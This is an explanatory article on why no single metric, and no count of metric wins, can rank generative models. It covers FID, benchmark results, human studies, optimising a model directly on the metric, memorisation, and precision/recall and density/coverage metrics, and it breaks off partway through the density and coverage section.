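# Why no single metric can rank generative models, and why counting metric wins misleads

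## How generative models are scored

A generative model is a program that learns from real examples and produces new ones of the same kind, such as photographs of faces, recordings of people walking, rows of a customer table or paragraphs of text. The new examples should look as if they came from the same source as the real ones, without repeating them. Researchers summarise how well a model does this with numerical metrics, which papers rely on to show that one model improves on another.

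No single metric settles which of two models is better, and neither does the win count, which is the number of metrics on which a model beats its rivals. The reasons lie in how researchers produce the scores.

### No answer key

It is easy to score a classifier by counting how often its answers match the known labels on a set of photographs. A program that generates pictures of dogs has no such labels to match, because any convincing dog is a right answer, including one that nobody has photographed. Scoring each picture separately is also not enough, because the model should produce, over many pictures, the whole range of dogs in its training data. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes the task as measuring the discrepancy between two sets of points, one real and one generated.

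People can judge the outputs instead, but Naeem and colleagues doubt that this is ideal because practitioners disagree about what a perfect model would do. Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues (2024) make much the same complaint in *Establishing a Unified Evaluation Framework for Human Motion Generation*. A rater who sees a few pictures at a time is also unlikely to notice that a whole breed is missing from the model's output.

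Another candidate is the likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to real examples. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, object that it depends heavily on assumptions about noise and that single samples can dominate it. They were working on generative adversarial networks (GANs), for which training on likelihood is infeasible. A GAN trains an image generator against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones.

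### From samples to a number

The remaining option is to compare a set of generated examples with a set of real ones, and the procedure is much the same across fields.

The evaluator first draws samples from the model. Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000 images for each measurement, which is still a common number. When the data have classes, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues recommend generating them in the same proportions as the real data. For example, if the real set has many walks and few throws, the generated set should too.

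The next choice is the reference set, the real examples that the generated ones are compared with. Heusel and colleagues used every image in the training data. For ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that most image research uses for comparisons, that is about 1.2 million images. Lee and Pak (2026) observe in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* that researchers rarely justify their choice of reference set and often inherit it from earlier benchmarks.

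Both sets of examples then go through an encoder, a trained network that turns each example into a list of numbers called its features. Raw pixels are a poor basis for measuring distance because shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can put it far from the original, even though nobody would see a difference. A good encoder puts examples that look alike close together. For images, the traditional choice is Inception-v3, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into classes. Evaluators discard its predicted class and use the 2,048 numbers from its last pooling layer as the features.

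Other kinds of data need other encoders. For human motion, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues train a classifier on real recordings, then remove its last layer and use the rest as the encoder. Tables can be encoded without a trained network. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) mostly rescales the numerical columns and gives each category its own zero-or-one column.

The last step reduces the two clouds of features to a number. Some metrics fit a simple shape to each cloud and compare the shapes, while others use the distances between neighbouring points. The shape-fitting method has spread most widely. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) lists versions for video and protein structures that change only the encoder.

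### Fidelity and diversity

A generative model can do badly in two different ways. Suppose someone trains two models on photographs of dogs of every breed. The first produces only golden retrievers, but each picture would pass for a photograph. It has high fidelity, meaning that its individual samples closely resemble real ones, but almost no diversity, because it covers hardly any of the variety in the real data. The second produces every breed, so it has high diversity, but its fidelity is low because the dogs have smeared fur and sometimes a fifth leg.

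Generated samples should cover the variety in the real data. The word "diversity" can mislead because it can also mean how much the generated samples differ from one another. One popular metric in motion research measures this second kind of diversity, as the average distance between random pairs of generated samples. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues point out that an untrained network producing random output can score higher on it than the real data. They therefore want the generated samples' score to be close to the real data's, not as high as possible.

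Researchers have developed pairs of metrics, such as precision and recall or density and coverage, to measure fidelity and diversity separately. The most widely used metric combines both into one number.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a metric for scoring generative models, in 2017. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the underlying distance to a 1957 paper by the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet on how far apart two probability distributions are.

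FID keeps two facts about each cloud of Inception features. One is the mean, the average value of each of the 2,048 features. The other is the covariance, a table of 2,048 rows and columns that records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. Write m and C for the mean and covariance of the real features, and m′ and C′ for those of the generated features. Then

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

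The first term is the squared distance between the two means, which is the sum of the squared differences for each feature. In the second term, Tr stands for the trace, the sum of the entries along a table's diagonal, and the power ½ means a matrix square root. If both covariances equal C, the bracket becomes C + C − 2C and the term is zero. FID is therefore zero when both the means and the covariances match. It has no upper limit, and lower is better. Despite its name, the FID reported in papers is the squared distance.

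With a single feature the formula becomes simple. The covariances shrink to the variances s² and s′², where s and s′ are the standard deviations, and the trace term becomes s² + s′² − 2ss′, which is (s − s′)². This leaves

FID = (m − m′)² + (s − s′)²

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues illustrate FID with two bell curves, one with mean 0 and variance 1, the other with mean 1.2 and variance 1.8. The squared difference between the means is 1.44. The squared difference between the standard deviations, 1 and about 1.34, is about 0.12, so the total is roughly 1.56. One can also plot each curve as a point, with its mean on one axis and its standard deviation on the other. FID is then the squared distance between the points, so every model on the same circle around the real data's point gets the same score, whether its error is in the mean, the standard deviation or both.

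FID replaced the Inception Score, which is high when the Inception network assigns each generated image to one class with high probability and the images together cover many classes. Heusel and colleagues objected that the Inception Score is calculated without comparing the generated images with real ones.

The paper that introduced FID tested the metric on a set of celebrity face photographs corrupted in six ways, including noise, blur, black rectangles and a growing share of unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the corruption each time. The test is reasonable but one-sided, because none of the six corruptions reduces the variety of the pictures while keeping them sharp.

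### Settings of the model and settings of the metric

Every published score depends partly on the settings of the model under test, because changing them changes the samples. These settings include the weights on the parts of the model's training loss, the number of steps it takes to turn noise into a picture, and the guidance strength, which controls how strongly it steers towards the requested class. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, measured the same trained image generator, DiT-XL/2, at an FID of 3.36 with 50 sampling steps and 1.92 with 250.

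Metric settings belong to the measurement. The encoder is one, the number of samples another, and metrics that look at neighbouring points also need a value for k, the number of nearest neighbours. Changing these leaves the model's behaviour exactly as it was and moves the score anyway. Two papers from 2026 happen to show this. Vashist and colleagues evaluated a range of ImageNet generators with 100,000 samples each, while Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, used 50,000. Five of the generators that appear in both are these:

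| Generator | FID in Yang and colleagues (50,000 samples) | FID in Vashist and colleagues (100,000 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| SiT-XL/2 | 2.12 | 1.74 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 1.65 |
| VAR-d30 | 1.97 | 1.63 |
| iMF-XL | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| Drifting-L | 1.53 | 1.24 |

The order is the same in each column, apart from a tie. The scores differ by 0.3 to 0.4 between columns, which is more than the gap between most neighbouring models in the table. Someone who compared SiT-XL/2's score in the right-hand column (1.74) with iMF-XL's in the left (1.82) would conclude that SiT-XL/2 is better, but both papers found the opposite.

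The sample count probably explains most of the difference. Vashist and colleagues also scored random subsets of real ImageNet training images against the whole training set. FID was 4.13 for 10,000 images, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. These scores are almost inversely proportional to the sample count, so doubling from 50,000 to 100,000 images should lower FID by about another 0.4. That is close to the difference between the two groups' results, though the groups may have differed in other ways too. A small sample gives poor estimates of the covariance table's roughly two million distinct entries.

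### Which model is best, and is it any good?

Räisä and colleagues distinguish relative evaluation, which compares models to find the best one, from absolute evaluation, which judges whether a given model is good. Most research papers report only relative evaluation. Someone who plans to rely on a model's output needs absolute evaluation, because the best model available for a hard problem may still be poor.

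Relative evaluation requires at least identical metric settings for every model. Yang and colleagues therefore drew fresh samples from the published versions of rival generators and scored them all in one pipeline, warning that the results might differ from those in the original papers. Absolute evaluation also requires a metric with known best and worst values that it can reach in practice. Räisä and colleagues tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity metrics and concluded that none was fit for absolute evaluation. For one fidelity metric, a score of about 0.5 was the best attainable on data with 64 dimensions but indicated bad data in fewer dimensions.

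The best possible FID is zero, but the test on real ImageNet photographs shows that even a perfect generator would score above zero with a finite sample. A raw FID of 3 is therefore hard to interpret. The usual remedy is to compare it with a real-data baseline, the score that real data get when used as the generated set. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compute this baseline for nearly all their metrics by randomly splitting the real features into two halves and treating one as the reference and the other as the model's output.

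The baseline has to be fair, though. Their dataset holds 1,191 motion sequences, so each half has about 600. If FID inflates in small samples as it does on ImageNet, a baseline from halves will be too generous to a model scored on the full number. The choice of real examples also matters. Yang and colleagues got 1.68 with 50,000 validation images, which ImageNet keeps separate from its training set. That is about twice the 0.85 that Vashist and colleagues found with the same number of training images. Those training images were already part of the reference set, so 1.68 is the better guide to what new real photographs would score.

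Yang and colleagues divide a model's Fréchet distance by that of the validation images. A ratio of 1 means the generated set is as far from the training data as unseen real photographs are, and a ratio of 2 means it is twice as far.

A score better than the baseline is harder to interpret. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues treat the real-data score as a floor. They consider the model with the lower FID to have higher fidelity, provided that its score stays above the baseline. They worry about copying, since a model that reproduced its training examples would score zero and offer nothing new. Yang and colleagues got below the baseline another way, by adjusting existing generators to reduce Fréchet distances directly, including the one based on Inception features. This required only stored means and covariances of the real features. One of these generators, pMF-H, scored 0.77, less than half the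 score of the validation images, but people shown its pictures beside real photographs still preferred the real ones more often.

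## Why one score cannot put models in order

The argument against ranking generative models by a single number has three premises. None of them is specific to FID, though most of the evidence involves FID.

### The argument

Quality has parts that vary separately. The golden-retriever generator had fidelity without diversity, and the one with smeared fur had diversity without fidelity. Another part is originality, meaning that the samples are not copies of the training data.

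A single score that combines fidelity and diversity determines how much a gain in one makes up for a loss in the other. Suppose model A has a fidelity of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.5, on scales from 0 to 1, while model B has 0.7 and 0.8. Adding the two numbers gives A 1.4 and B 1.5, so B ranks higher. Counting fidelity twice gives A 2.3 and B 2.2, so A ranks higher. FID also makes such a trade-off, which depends on its formula and the Inception features, not on what anyone needs the images for.

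Different uses require different things from a generative model. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) contrasts compressing images with reconstructing them. A compression program gives short codes to images to which its model assigns high probability, so it needs a model that gives every plausible image a reasonable probability. A program that fills a hole in a damaged photograph may need only one plausible filling.

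No single score therefore orders models correctly for everyone. When one model is ahead on fidelity and another on diversity, two users with different needs can rank them in opposite orders and both be right. A single number may still be enough for one user with one purpose, and if the gap between two models is large enough, their order will be the same under almost any weighting of fidelity and diversity.

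### Three failures with the same score

The Fréchet distance for a single feature shows how much information a score can leave out. Suppose the feature is the size of a dog, scaled so that real dogs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The distance is then the square of the model's mean plus the squared difference between its standard deviation and 1.

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Fréchet distance | Samples more than 2 from the real mean |
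|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real dogs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| Narrow | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | almost none |
| Wide | 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 18% |
| Shifted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 7% |

Each of the narrow model's samples is believable, but large and small breeds hardly appear. About 95% of its dogs are within 1 unit of the average size, compared with 68% of real dogs. The wide model covers every size but produces far too many giants and miniatures. The shifted model has the right amount of variety, but its dogs are all somewhat too big.

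An advertiser who wants one convincing picture of a dog would do best with the narrow model. Someone making training pictures for a dog detector would probably choose the wide one, because a detector trained without Great Danes may miss them. All three models score 0.25, so the score can't help either person choose.

A model can have a Fréchet distance of zero and still fail to match the real data. Suppose a model draws dogs of only two sizes, −1 and +1, equally often. These sizes have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the same as the real dogs, so the distance is zero even though the model never draws a dog of average size. Vashist and colleagues make the same point with a flat distribution that has the same mean and covariance as a bell curve but lacks its tails.

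### Likelihood and good samples

This problem predates FID. In 2015, researchers usually judged image models by average log-likelihood, by how the samples looked, or by a Parzen window estimate, which approximates the likelihood. Theis and colleagues showed that these three measures are largely independent of one another when the data has many dimensions.

A program that stores enough training images and outputs one at random will produce convincing pictures, but its likelihood is poor because it gives almost no probability to photographs it has not stored.

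A model whose output is noise 99 times out of 100 can also have a much higher likelihood than a rival whose pictures all look fine. Suppose 99% of a good model's output is replaced with noise. The mixture still gives every real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model gave it, so the log-likelihood falls by at most ln 100, about 4.61 nats (a nat is the unit of log-probability under natural logarithms). By comparison, the log-likelihoods of two models can differ by thousands of nats, even for photographs of just 32 by 32 pixels.

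Parzen window estimates did worse still. Researchers used them for models whose likelihood nobody could calculate. The evaluator places a small bell curve on each generated sample, treats the sum of the curves as the model's distribution, and measures how probable real test images are under it. Theis and colleagues tested the method on a standard set of handwritten digits. Real training images, used as the generated samples, scored 243 nats. They then sorted the training digits into 10,000 clusters and used randomly drawn cluster averages as the samples. These scored 313, higher than the real digits and every trained model in the comparison, although a model that can only output those averages has a true log-likelihood of minus infinity.

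Their advice was to evaluate a model on the application it is meant for. The field instead settled on FID two years later.

### The ImageNet benchmark of November 2026

Vashist and colleagues published the largest set of scores for comparing FID with other measures on current models. Their benchmark has 32 entries, all of which generate ImageNet pictures of a requested class. Some entries are the same model at a different size or with a different number of sampling steps. For each entry, they generated 100,000 images using the developers' released weights and default settings. They did this three times with fresh samples to see how much the scores varied.

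They calculated FID and FD-DINOv2, the same distance on features from the newer DINOv2 encoder, against the full ImageNet training set. They calculated precision, recall and both directions of Chamfer distance against 100,000 randomly chosen training images. Chamfer distance averages how far each image in one set is from the nearest image in the other. They proposed this measure themselves, so they have an interest in showing that FID does badly.

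| Generator | FID (lower is better) | FD-DINOv2 (lower) | Precision (higher) | Recall (higher) | Chamfer fidelity (lower) | Chamfer coverage (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting-L | 1.24 | 213.14 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 68.96 | 57.05 |
| iMF-XL/2 | 1.48 | 138.65 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 61.67 | 54.47 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 318.00 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 76.17 | 62.56 |
| DiT-XL/2 (250 steps) | 1.92 | 108.55 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 58.00 | 53.91 |
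| RAR-XL | 1.19 | 263.36 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 67.59 | 56.91 |

Drifting-L and iMF-XL/2 both generate an image in one step. Drifting-L has the better FID but is worse on every other measure. Chance does not explain its FID lead of 0.24, since each model's FID varied by only about 0.01 between runs. StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, and DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model that refines noise over many steps, have nearly equal FIDs, but StyleGAN-XL's FD-DINOv2 is almost three times as high, and lower is better. RAR-XL, which builds an image piece by piece, has the best FID in the table but is worse than DiT-XL/2 on every other measure.

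The five losses out of six are not independent evidence, because all five measures use DINOv2 features. One could read the table as a disagreement between two encoders. Yang and colleagues provide a useful check because they did not use Chamfer distance. They calculated each model's ratio to the validation images with six encoders and averaged the results. Drifting-L scored 10.92 and iMF-XL 8.39, where lower is better, so the order again reversed.

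These reversals come from what the encoder's features respond to, not from a trade-off between fidelity and diversity, because iMF-XL/2 is ahead of Drifting-L on both. The benchmark does contain such trade-offs, as with VAR-d24 and VAR-d30, two sizes of one generator. The smaller one's images lie closer to real photographs (57.83 against 58.29 on Chamfer fidelity), while the larger one covers the real photographs better (52.77 against 53.36 on Chamfer coverage). The larger also has the better FID (1.63 against 1.85), but someone who cares mainly about how each picture looks might reasonably choose the smaller.

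### Asking people

People can judge images without using an encoder. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran a human experiment on generative models, the largest they knew of at the time. They generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models, trained on four collections: small pictures of common objects, ImageNet, faces and bedrooms.

The experiment collected about 207,000 responses from 1,036 paid participants, with at least 25 for each model. Each participant practised on 40 images and then judged whether each of 200 more was real or fake. Half of the 200 were real and half came from a single model. Participants learned the right answer after every choice. A model's human error rate is the share of the 200 images that people classified wrongly. A rate of 0.5 would mean that they were guessing.

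On ImageNet, the human error rate was 0.153 for StyleGAN-XL and 0.286 for DiT-XL/2, so people were much better at spotting the GAN's images, although the two models have almost the same FID in the 2026 benchmark. This result supports the benchmark's other measures without relying on DINOv2. Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between human error rate and any common metric on Inception features, except on the dataset of small images. Diffusion models usually fooled people most often, yet GANs often had the lower FID. Replacing Inception with DINOv2 removed most of the disagreement.

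FID might still have been right if the diffusion models had gained realism by losing diversity, which the participants could not see. Stein and colleagues checked this by measuring the variety among each model's images within single ImageNet classes, and found that diversity did not explain the pattern. For instance, GigaGAN's variety was further from that of the real data than most of the diffusion models' was, but GigaGAN still had a better FID than they did.

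Some researchers now report FD-DINOv2 beside FID, as *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) does, citing this study. Later comparisons have mostly confirmed that metrics computed on Inception features agree poorly with human judgement. *GICDM* (2026) found almost no significant correlation between human scores and any of its distance-based metrics on Inception features. For faces, it found none worth reporting on the newer encoders either, so switching to DINOv2 does not fully solve the problem. In *TRIG* (2026), which proposes a rival metric for the realism of textures, FID, for which lower is better, was higher for images that people rated as more realistic.

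### Training on the metric

Researchers have chosen model designs by their FID for years. Yang and colleagues went further and beat the real-data baseline by tuning a generator directly on the Fréchet distance that FID measures. A reliable estimate of that distance needs tens of thousands of images, but one training step can handle only about a thousand. They therefore keep running averages of the feature means and covariances over recently generated images. Each step calculates the distance from those averages and adjusts the generator through only its latest 1,024 images.

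The lowest FID in the 2026 benchmark, 0.39, belongs to two generators that Vashist and colleagues had tuned this way on Inception features. The table gives their scores for both generators before and after tuning.

| Generator | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H before tuning | 1.97 | 111.19 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| pMF-H after tuning | 0.39 | 68.44 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| JiT-H before tuning | 1.65 | 79.93 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
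| JiT-H after tuning | 0.39 | 124.22 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

Tuning improved pMF-H on every measure but made JiT-H worse on every measure except FID, which fell to less than a quarter of its old value. The comparison somewhat undervalues the tuned JiT-H, which generates an image in one pass through the network, while the original needs 99. Even so, the two tuned models have the same FID, 0.39, while their FD-DINOv2 scores differ by a factor of almost two.

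Yang and colleagues tuned a smaller generator, pMF-B, using other encoders as targets. Each tuned version did best on the encoder it had trained on. Tuning on Inception features gave an FID of 0.81, while tuning on SigLIP, an encoder that learned from images paired with text, gave 7.71. But the SigLIP version had a much better average over six encoders, 5.85 against 10.81 for the Inception version. Judging by eye, the researchers found that the version with the best FID did not produce the best pictures.

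They also deliberately tuned a model to improve its Inception-based scores, using a learning rate 100 times their usual one. Its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, and its Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for real validation photographs. But its pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours. The researchers cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it.

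A low FID used to be decent indirect evidence of image quality, because developers mostly got one by making better pictures. Training directly on the score weakens that evidence, so a reader now needs to know whether the developers optimised it before concluding anything from it. *AdvFD* (2026), a follow-up, calls this problem "Fréchet hacking" and tries to reduce it by adding an encoder that keeps changing as the generator trains.

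Even so, the training method did improve the images in the judgment of human raters. Yang and colleagues asked 17 people to compare grids of nine images and collected 2,929 votes. For all three families of generator, people preferred the version tuned on three encoders together to the original.

### Copying the training data

A program that outputs its stored training photographs gets a perfect FID of zero without a generator, because its output is the reference set.

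A model can get an excellent FID by reproducing a small fraction of its training photographs. A program that memorised the 50,000 real training images that scored 0.85 would get the same score. Vashist and colleagues then made a 50,000-image sample from copies of only 20,000 different photographs, under 2% of the training set. Its FID was 1.82, about the same as DiT-XL/2's.

Changing the encoder does not help, because copied training images also match the training set on DINOv2 features. Using held-out photographs as the reference is not much better, because the copied images come from the same source and should score as well as any fresh set of real photographs.

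Stein and colleagues found metrics for detecting copying unreliable. They tested three on the small-picture collection, where they had already found models reproducing training images almost pixel for pixel. For two of the metrics, they could replace the training images with test images, which the models had never seen. The results barely changed, so those metrics were responding mainly to something other than copying. The third metric correlated poorly with the amount of copying.

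They recommend looking for copies directly. For each generated image, one finds the nearest training image by pixel distance and compares that distance with the training image's distance from its own neighbours. An unusually small ratio suggests a copy. Users must tune the threshold by hand for each model and dataset, so the method can flag possible copying but cannot rank models. On ImageNet, Stein and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying, and fewer than 0.5% of DiT-XL/2's images closely reproduced the content of a training photograph. Copying probably does not explain the low FIDs of that generation of models, but FID alone could not have shown this.

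### Would a better measure do?

One could reply that FID is crude because it compares only means and covariances, whereas a true divergence between distributions is zero only when they match exactly. The best-known divergence, Kullback–Leibler (KL), is the average over real examples of the log ratio of each example's probability under the real distribution to its probability under the model.

The reply is correct about perfect models, but two true divergences can put imperfect models in opposite orders. Under the KL divergence, the model with only two sizes of dog would no longer get a perfect score, and a program that outputs stored photographs would do terribly because it gives no probability to anything else. The KL divergence heavily penalizes models that miss part of the real data, while its reverse, which averages over the model's samples, heavily penalizes models that produce things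 that are rare in reality. For example, if the real data has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the KL divergence is 0.81 for a narrow model with standard deviation 0.5 and 0.32 for a wide one with standard deviation 2. The reverse KL divergence is 0.32 for the narrow model and 0.81 for the wide one.

Theis and colleagues got a similar result by fitting one round bell curve to data that came in several clusters. Minimising the KL divergence stretched the curve over all the clusters and the empty space between them. Minimising either of two other measures of distance placed the curve over only one cluster.

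It is less clear how often this matters in practice. In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) treated 100,000 pictures generated by Image-GPT as the real data. Image-GPT gives the exact probability of every picture it generates, so the divergences can be calculated. They then trained models of several sizes on those pictures and ranked saved versions by different measures. The KL and reverse KL rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.89, so they agreed on about 94% of pairs. FID agreed with KL on about 85% and moved erratically among models that were close together.

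So divergences with opposite biases can agree most of the time, which is a reason not to exaggerate the problem. But the agreement may be partly due to the choice of models. They came from two families and differed mainly in size and training time, so a better one was probably better at everything. The method also works only for models whose probabilities can be computed, which excludes GANs.

Human preference also falls short as a single score because it doesn't measure diversity well. It is a strong measure of fidelity, since people are the ones who will look at the pictures, and *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) still treats human error rate as a practical reference for judging metrics. But Betzalel and colleagues point out that a model could get a good rating by returning a single good output. Stein and colleagues report a milder case in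 practice, where strong guidance raised DiT-XL/2's human error rate from 0.286 to 0.330 but visibly reduced the variety within each class.

People's rankings also depend on the question they are asked. Çağlar and Temizel (2026), in *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance*, analysed answers from 88 participants about satellite images. In one task, participants saw a real image with its land-cover map, which marks areas such as fields and buildings, and chose among pictures that three generators had made from that map. They chose the three generators' pictures 39%, 33% and 28% of the time. In another task, they rated single images for realism from 1 to 5, and the generators, in the same order, averaged 2.51, 2.80 and 2.96. The realism ratings therefore reversed the ranking from the first task.

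### When one number is enough

The argument assumes that users need different things, so it doesn't apply when the purpose is fixed. For example, someone who wants synthetic satellite images for training a land-cover classifier can train the classifier on each generator's images and measure its accuracy on real ones. That single number ranks the generators correctly for that job.

This does not justify using FID as the single score. Çağlar and Temizel found that visual fidelity did not reliably predict how useful images were for training, and that synthetic images with poor fidelity scores could still improve a classifier when mixed with real ones. The noisy mixture described by Theis and colleagues is an extreme example. Its samples are useless 99% of the time, but when it is given a real photograph with missing pixels, its good component is far more likely than the noise to have produced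 that photograph, so the mixture fills the gap almost exactly as the good model would.

The other exception is dominance, where one model is at least as good as another on every chosen measure and better on at least one. The dominant model then scores at least as high on any overall score that never gets worse when one part of quality improves and the others stay the same. The exchange rate between measures doesn't matter, because choosing the dominant model sacrifices nothing on any of them. In the 2026 benchmark, DiT-XL/2 with 250 sampling steps dominates the same model with 50 steps on all six measures, with FD-DINOv2 improving from 168.70 to 108.55. Dominance still depends on the choice of measures, and adding speed would end it here.

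iMF-XL/2 dominates Drifting-L on the five DINOv2-based measures, but FID ranks Drifting-L higher. If those five measures together capture quality, FID puts the two models in the wrong order. But the Inception features that FID uses may reflect a real advantage of Drifting-L that DINOv2 features do not capture. Scores from these two encoders cannot settle which explanation is right, and a comparison by human judges would be a better test.

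## Measuring fidelity and diversity separately

One way around the limits of a single score is to score fidelity and diversity separately. Researchers have proposed at least seven such pairs of metrics since 2018. Most borrow the names precision and recall from classification, where precision is the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds.

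### The precision-recall curve

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compares two GANs trained on handwritten digits. Both had an FID of 49, but one drew good versions of only some digits, while the other drew all ten badly. Precision was meant to measure how much of the model's output the real data could have produced, and recall how much of the real data the model could have produced.

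Suppose half of all real dogs are labradors and half are poodles. A model that draws only labradors has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. A model that draws 90% labradors and 10% poodles is harder to score, because both breeds appear but in the wrong proportions. This could count as a loss of recall, since the model draws too few poodles, or a loss of precision, since it draws too many labradors.

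Sajjadi and colleagues allowed every way of dividing the blame and plotted the results as a curve. Write P for the real distribution and Q for the model's. The model has precision α at recall β if some distribution μ satisfies both of these equations:

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P

Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q

Here μ is the part the two distributions share, ν_P is what the model misses, and ν_Q is what it produces in excess. If μ is the output of the 90/10 model, precision is 1 and recall is 5/9, or about 0.56, because the real data has only five-ninths of the labradors it would need to contain all of μ. If μ is the real data, recall is 1 and precision is 0.2, because the model has only a fifth of the poodles it would need.

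The rest of the curve comes from a formula with a parameter λ, which runs over all positive numbers:

α(λ) = Σ min(λP(ω), Q(ω)) and β(λ) = α(λ)/λ

The sum is over the categories ω, here the two breeds. At λ = 1, precision and recall are both min(0.5, 0.9) + min(0.5, 0.1) = 0.6. This equals 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions.

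Photographs don't come in a short list of categories, so Sajjadi and colleagues pooled the Inception features of the real and generated images, sorted them into 20 clusters, and compared how many images of each kind fell into each cluster. The precision-recall curves of the two digit GANs crossed at a recall of about 0.6. Below that recall, the GAN that drew only some digits had the higher precision, and above it the other one did.

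*Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) derives the same curve from the errors of a classifier that tries to tell real samples from generated ones. A classifier's weighted error is λ times the share of real samples it calls generated, plus the share of generated samples it calls real. The precision at λ is the smallest weighted error that any classifier can achieve. In the dog example with λ = 1, the best classifier calls every labrador generated and every poodle real. It misclassifies 50% of the real dogs and 10% of the generated ones, so the precision is again 0.6.

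### What two numbers leave out

A curve is awkward to put in a results table. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore proposed summarising it with two F-scores, which combine precision p and recall r:

F_b = (1 + b²)pr / (b²p + r)

The highest value along the curve for b = 8 heavily favours recall, and the highest value for b = 1/8 heavily favours precision. The 90/10 model scores 0.94 and 0.99 respectively, both close to perfect, even though it generates only a fifth of the right number of poodles.

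Most later pairs of metrics instead estimate the two ends of the curve. The highest precision is the probability that a generated sample falls within the support of the real data, the region where real examples can occur. The highest recall is the probability that a real example falls within the support of the model. Both are 1 for the 90/10 model, and they would still be 1 if only one dog in a thousand were a poodle.

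Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, object that very different distributions can get perfect precision and recall if they share a support. The difference appears only between the two ends of the precision-recall curve. They therefore estimate the whole curve with simple nearest-neighbour classifiers, which avoids training a neural network for each point.

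Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, argue that the two end points are enough to separate sample quality from coverage. They meant people to report both scores beside a measure such as FID that responds to proportions. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the two scores.

They also objected to how the clustering method handles truncation, a setting that restricts a GAN to its more typical outputs, giving better pictures with less variety. Truncation packs many generated images into a small region, and a cluster there may contain hardly any real images, so the method reports low precision. In a comparison of four versions of the face generator StyleGAN, it gave the lowest precision to the heavily truncated one, although that version's pictures were of high quality.

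### Improved precision and recall

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replace the clusters with a ball around each point. Each ball extends to the point's k-th nearest neighbour in the same set, real or generated, so it is small where points are crowded and large where they are sparse. Together, the balls around the real points approximate the support of the real data, and those around the generated points approximate the support of the model's distribution.

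Improved precision is the fraction of generated points that lie inside at least one real point's ball. Improved recall is the fraction of real points that lie inside at least one generated point's ball. The real points are x₁ to x_N, the generated points are y₁ to y_M, and B(·) is the ball around a point. 1[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

precision = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[yⱼ is in B(xᵢ) for some i]

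recall = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[xᵢ is in B(yⱼ) for some j]

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used k = 3 and 50,000 images from each side. Most papers now drop the word "improved".

For example, suppose the real points are 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the generated points are 0.5, 1.5, 9 and 15. With k = 1, the ball around each point reaches to the nearest other point in the same set.

| Point | Distance to nearest neighbour | Ball |
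|---|---|---|
| Real 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Real 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Real 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Real 10 | 8 | 2 to 18 |
| Generated 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Generated 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Generated 9 | 6 | 3 to 15 |
| Generated 15 | 6 | 9 to 21 |

Precision is 1 because every generated point lies in some real ball. The real outlier at 10 is 8 away from its nearest neighbour, so its ball stretches from 2 to 18 and contains the generated points at 9 and 15, although 15 is far from any real point. Without the outlier, precision would fall to 0.5.

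Recall is also 1. The real points 0, 1 and 2 lie in the balls around 0.5 and 1.5, and the outlier lies in the balls around 9 and 15. Those two balls are large because the generated points at 9 and 15 are isolated.

Recall can therefore rise when a model gets worse, because removing generated points leaves the others further apart and makes their balls bigger. In an experiment on radiology images in *M3-Score* (2026), recall at one encoder layer rose from 0.086 to 0.308 as the researchers removed 80% of the generated set.

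### Density and coverage

Naeem and colleagues designed density and coverage to reduce the influence of outliers. For each generated point, density counts how many balls around real points contain it, whereas precision records only whether at least one does. Density is the average count divided by k. Coverage is the fraction of real points whose own ball contains at least one generated point.

density = (1/(kM)) Σⱼ Σᵢ 1[yⱼ is in B(xᵢ)]

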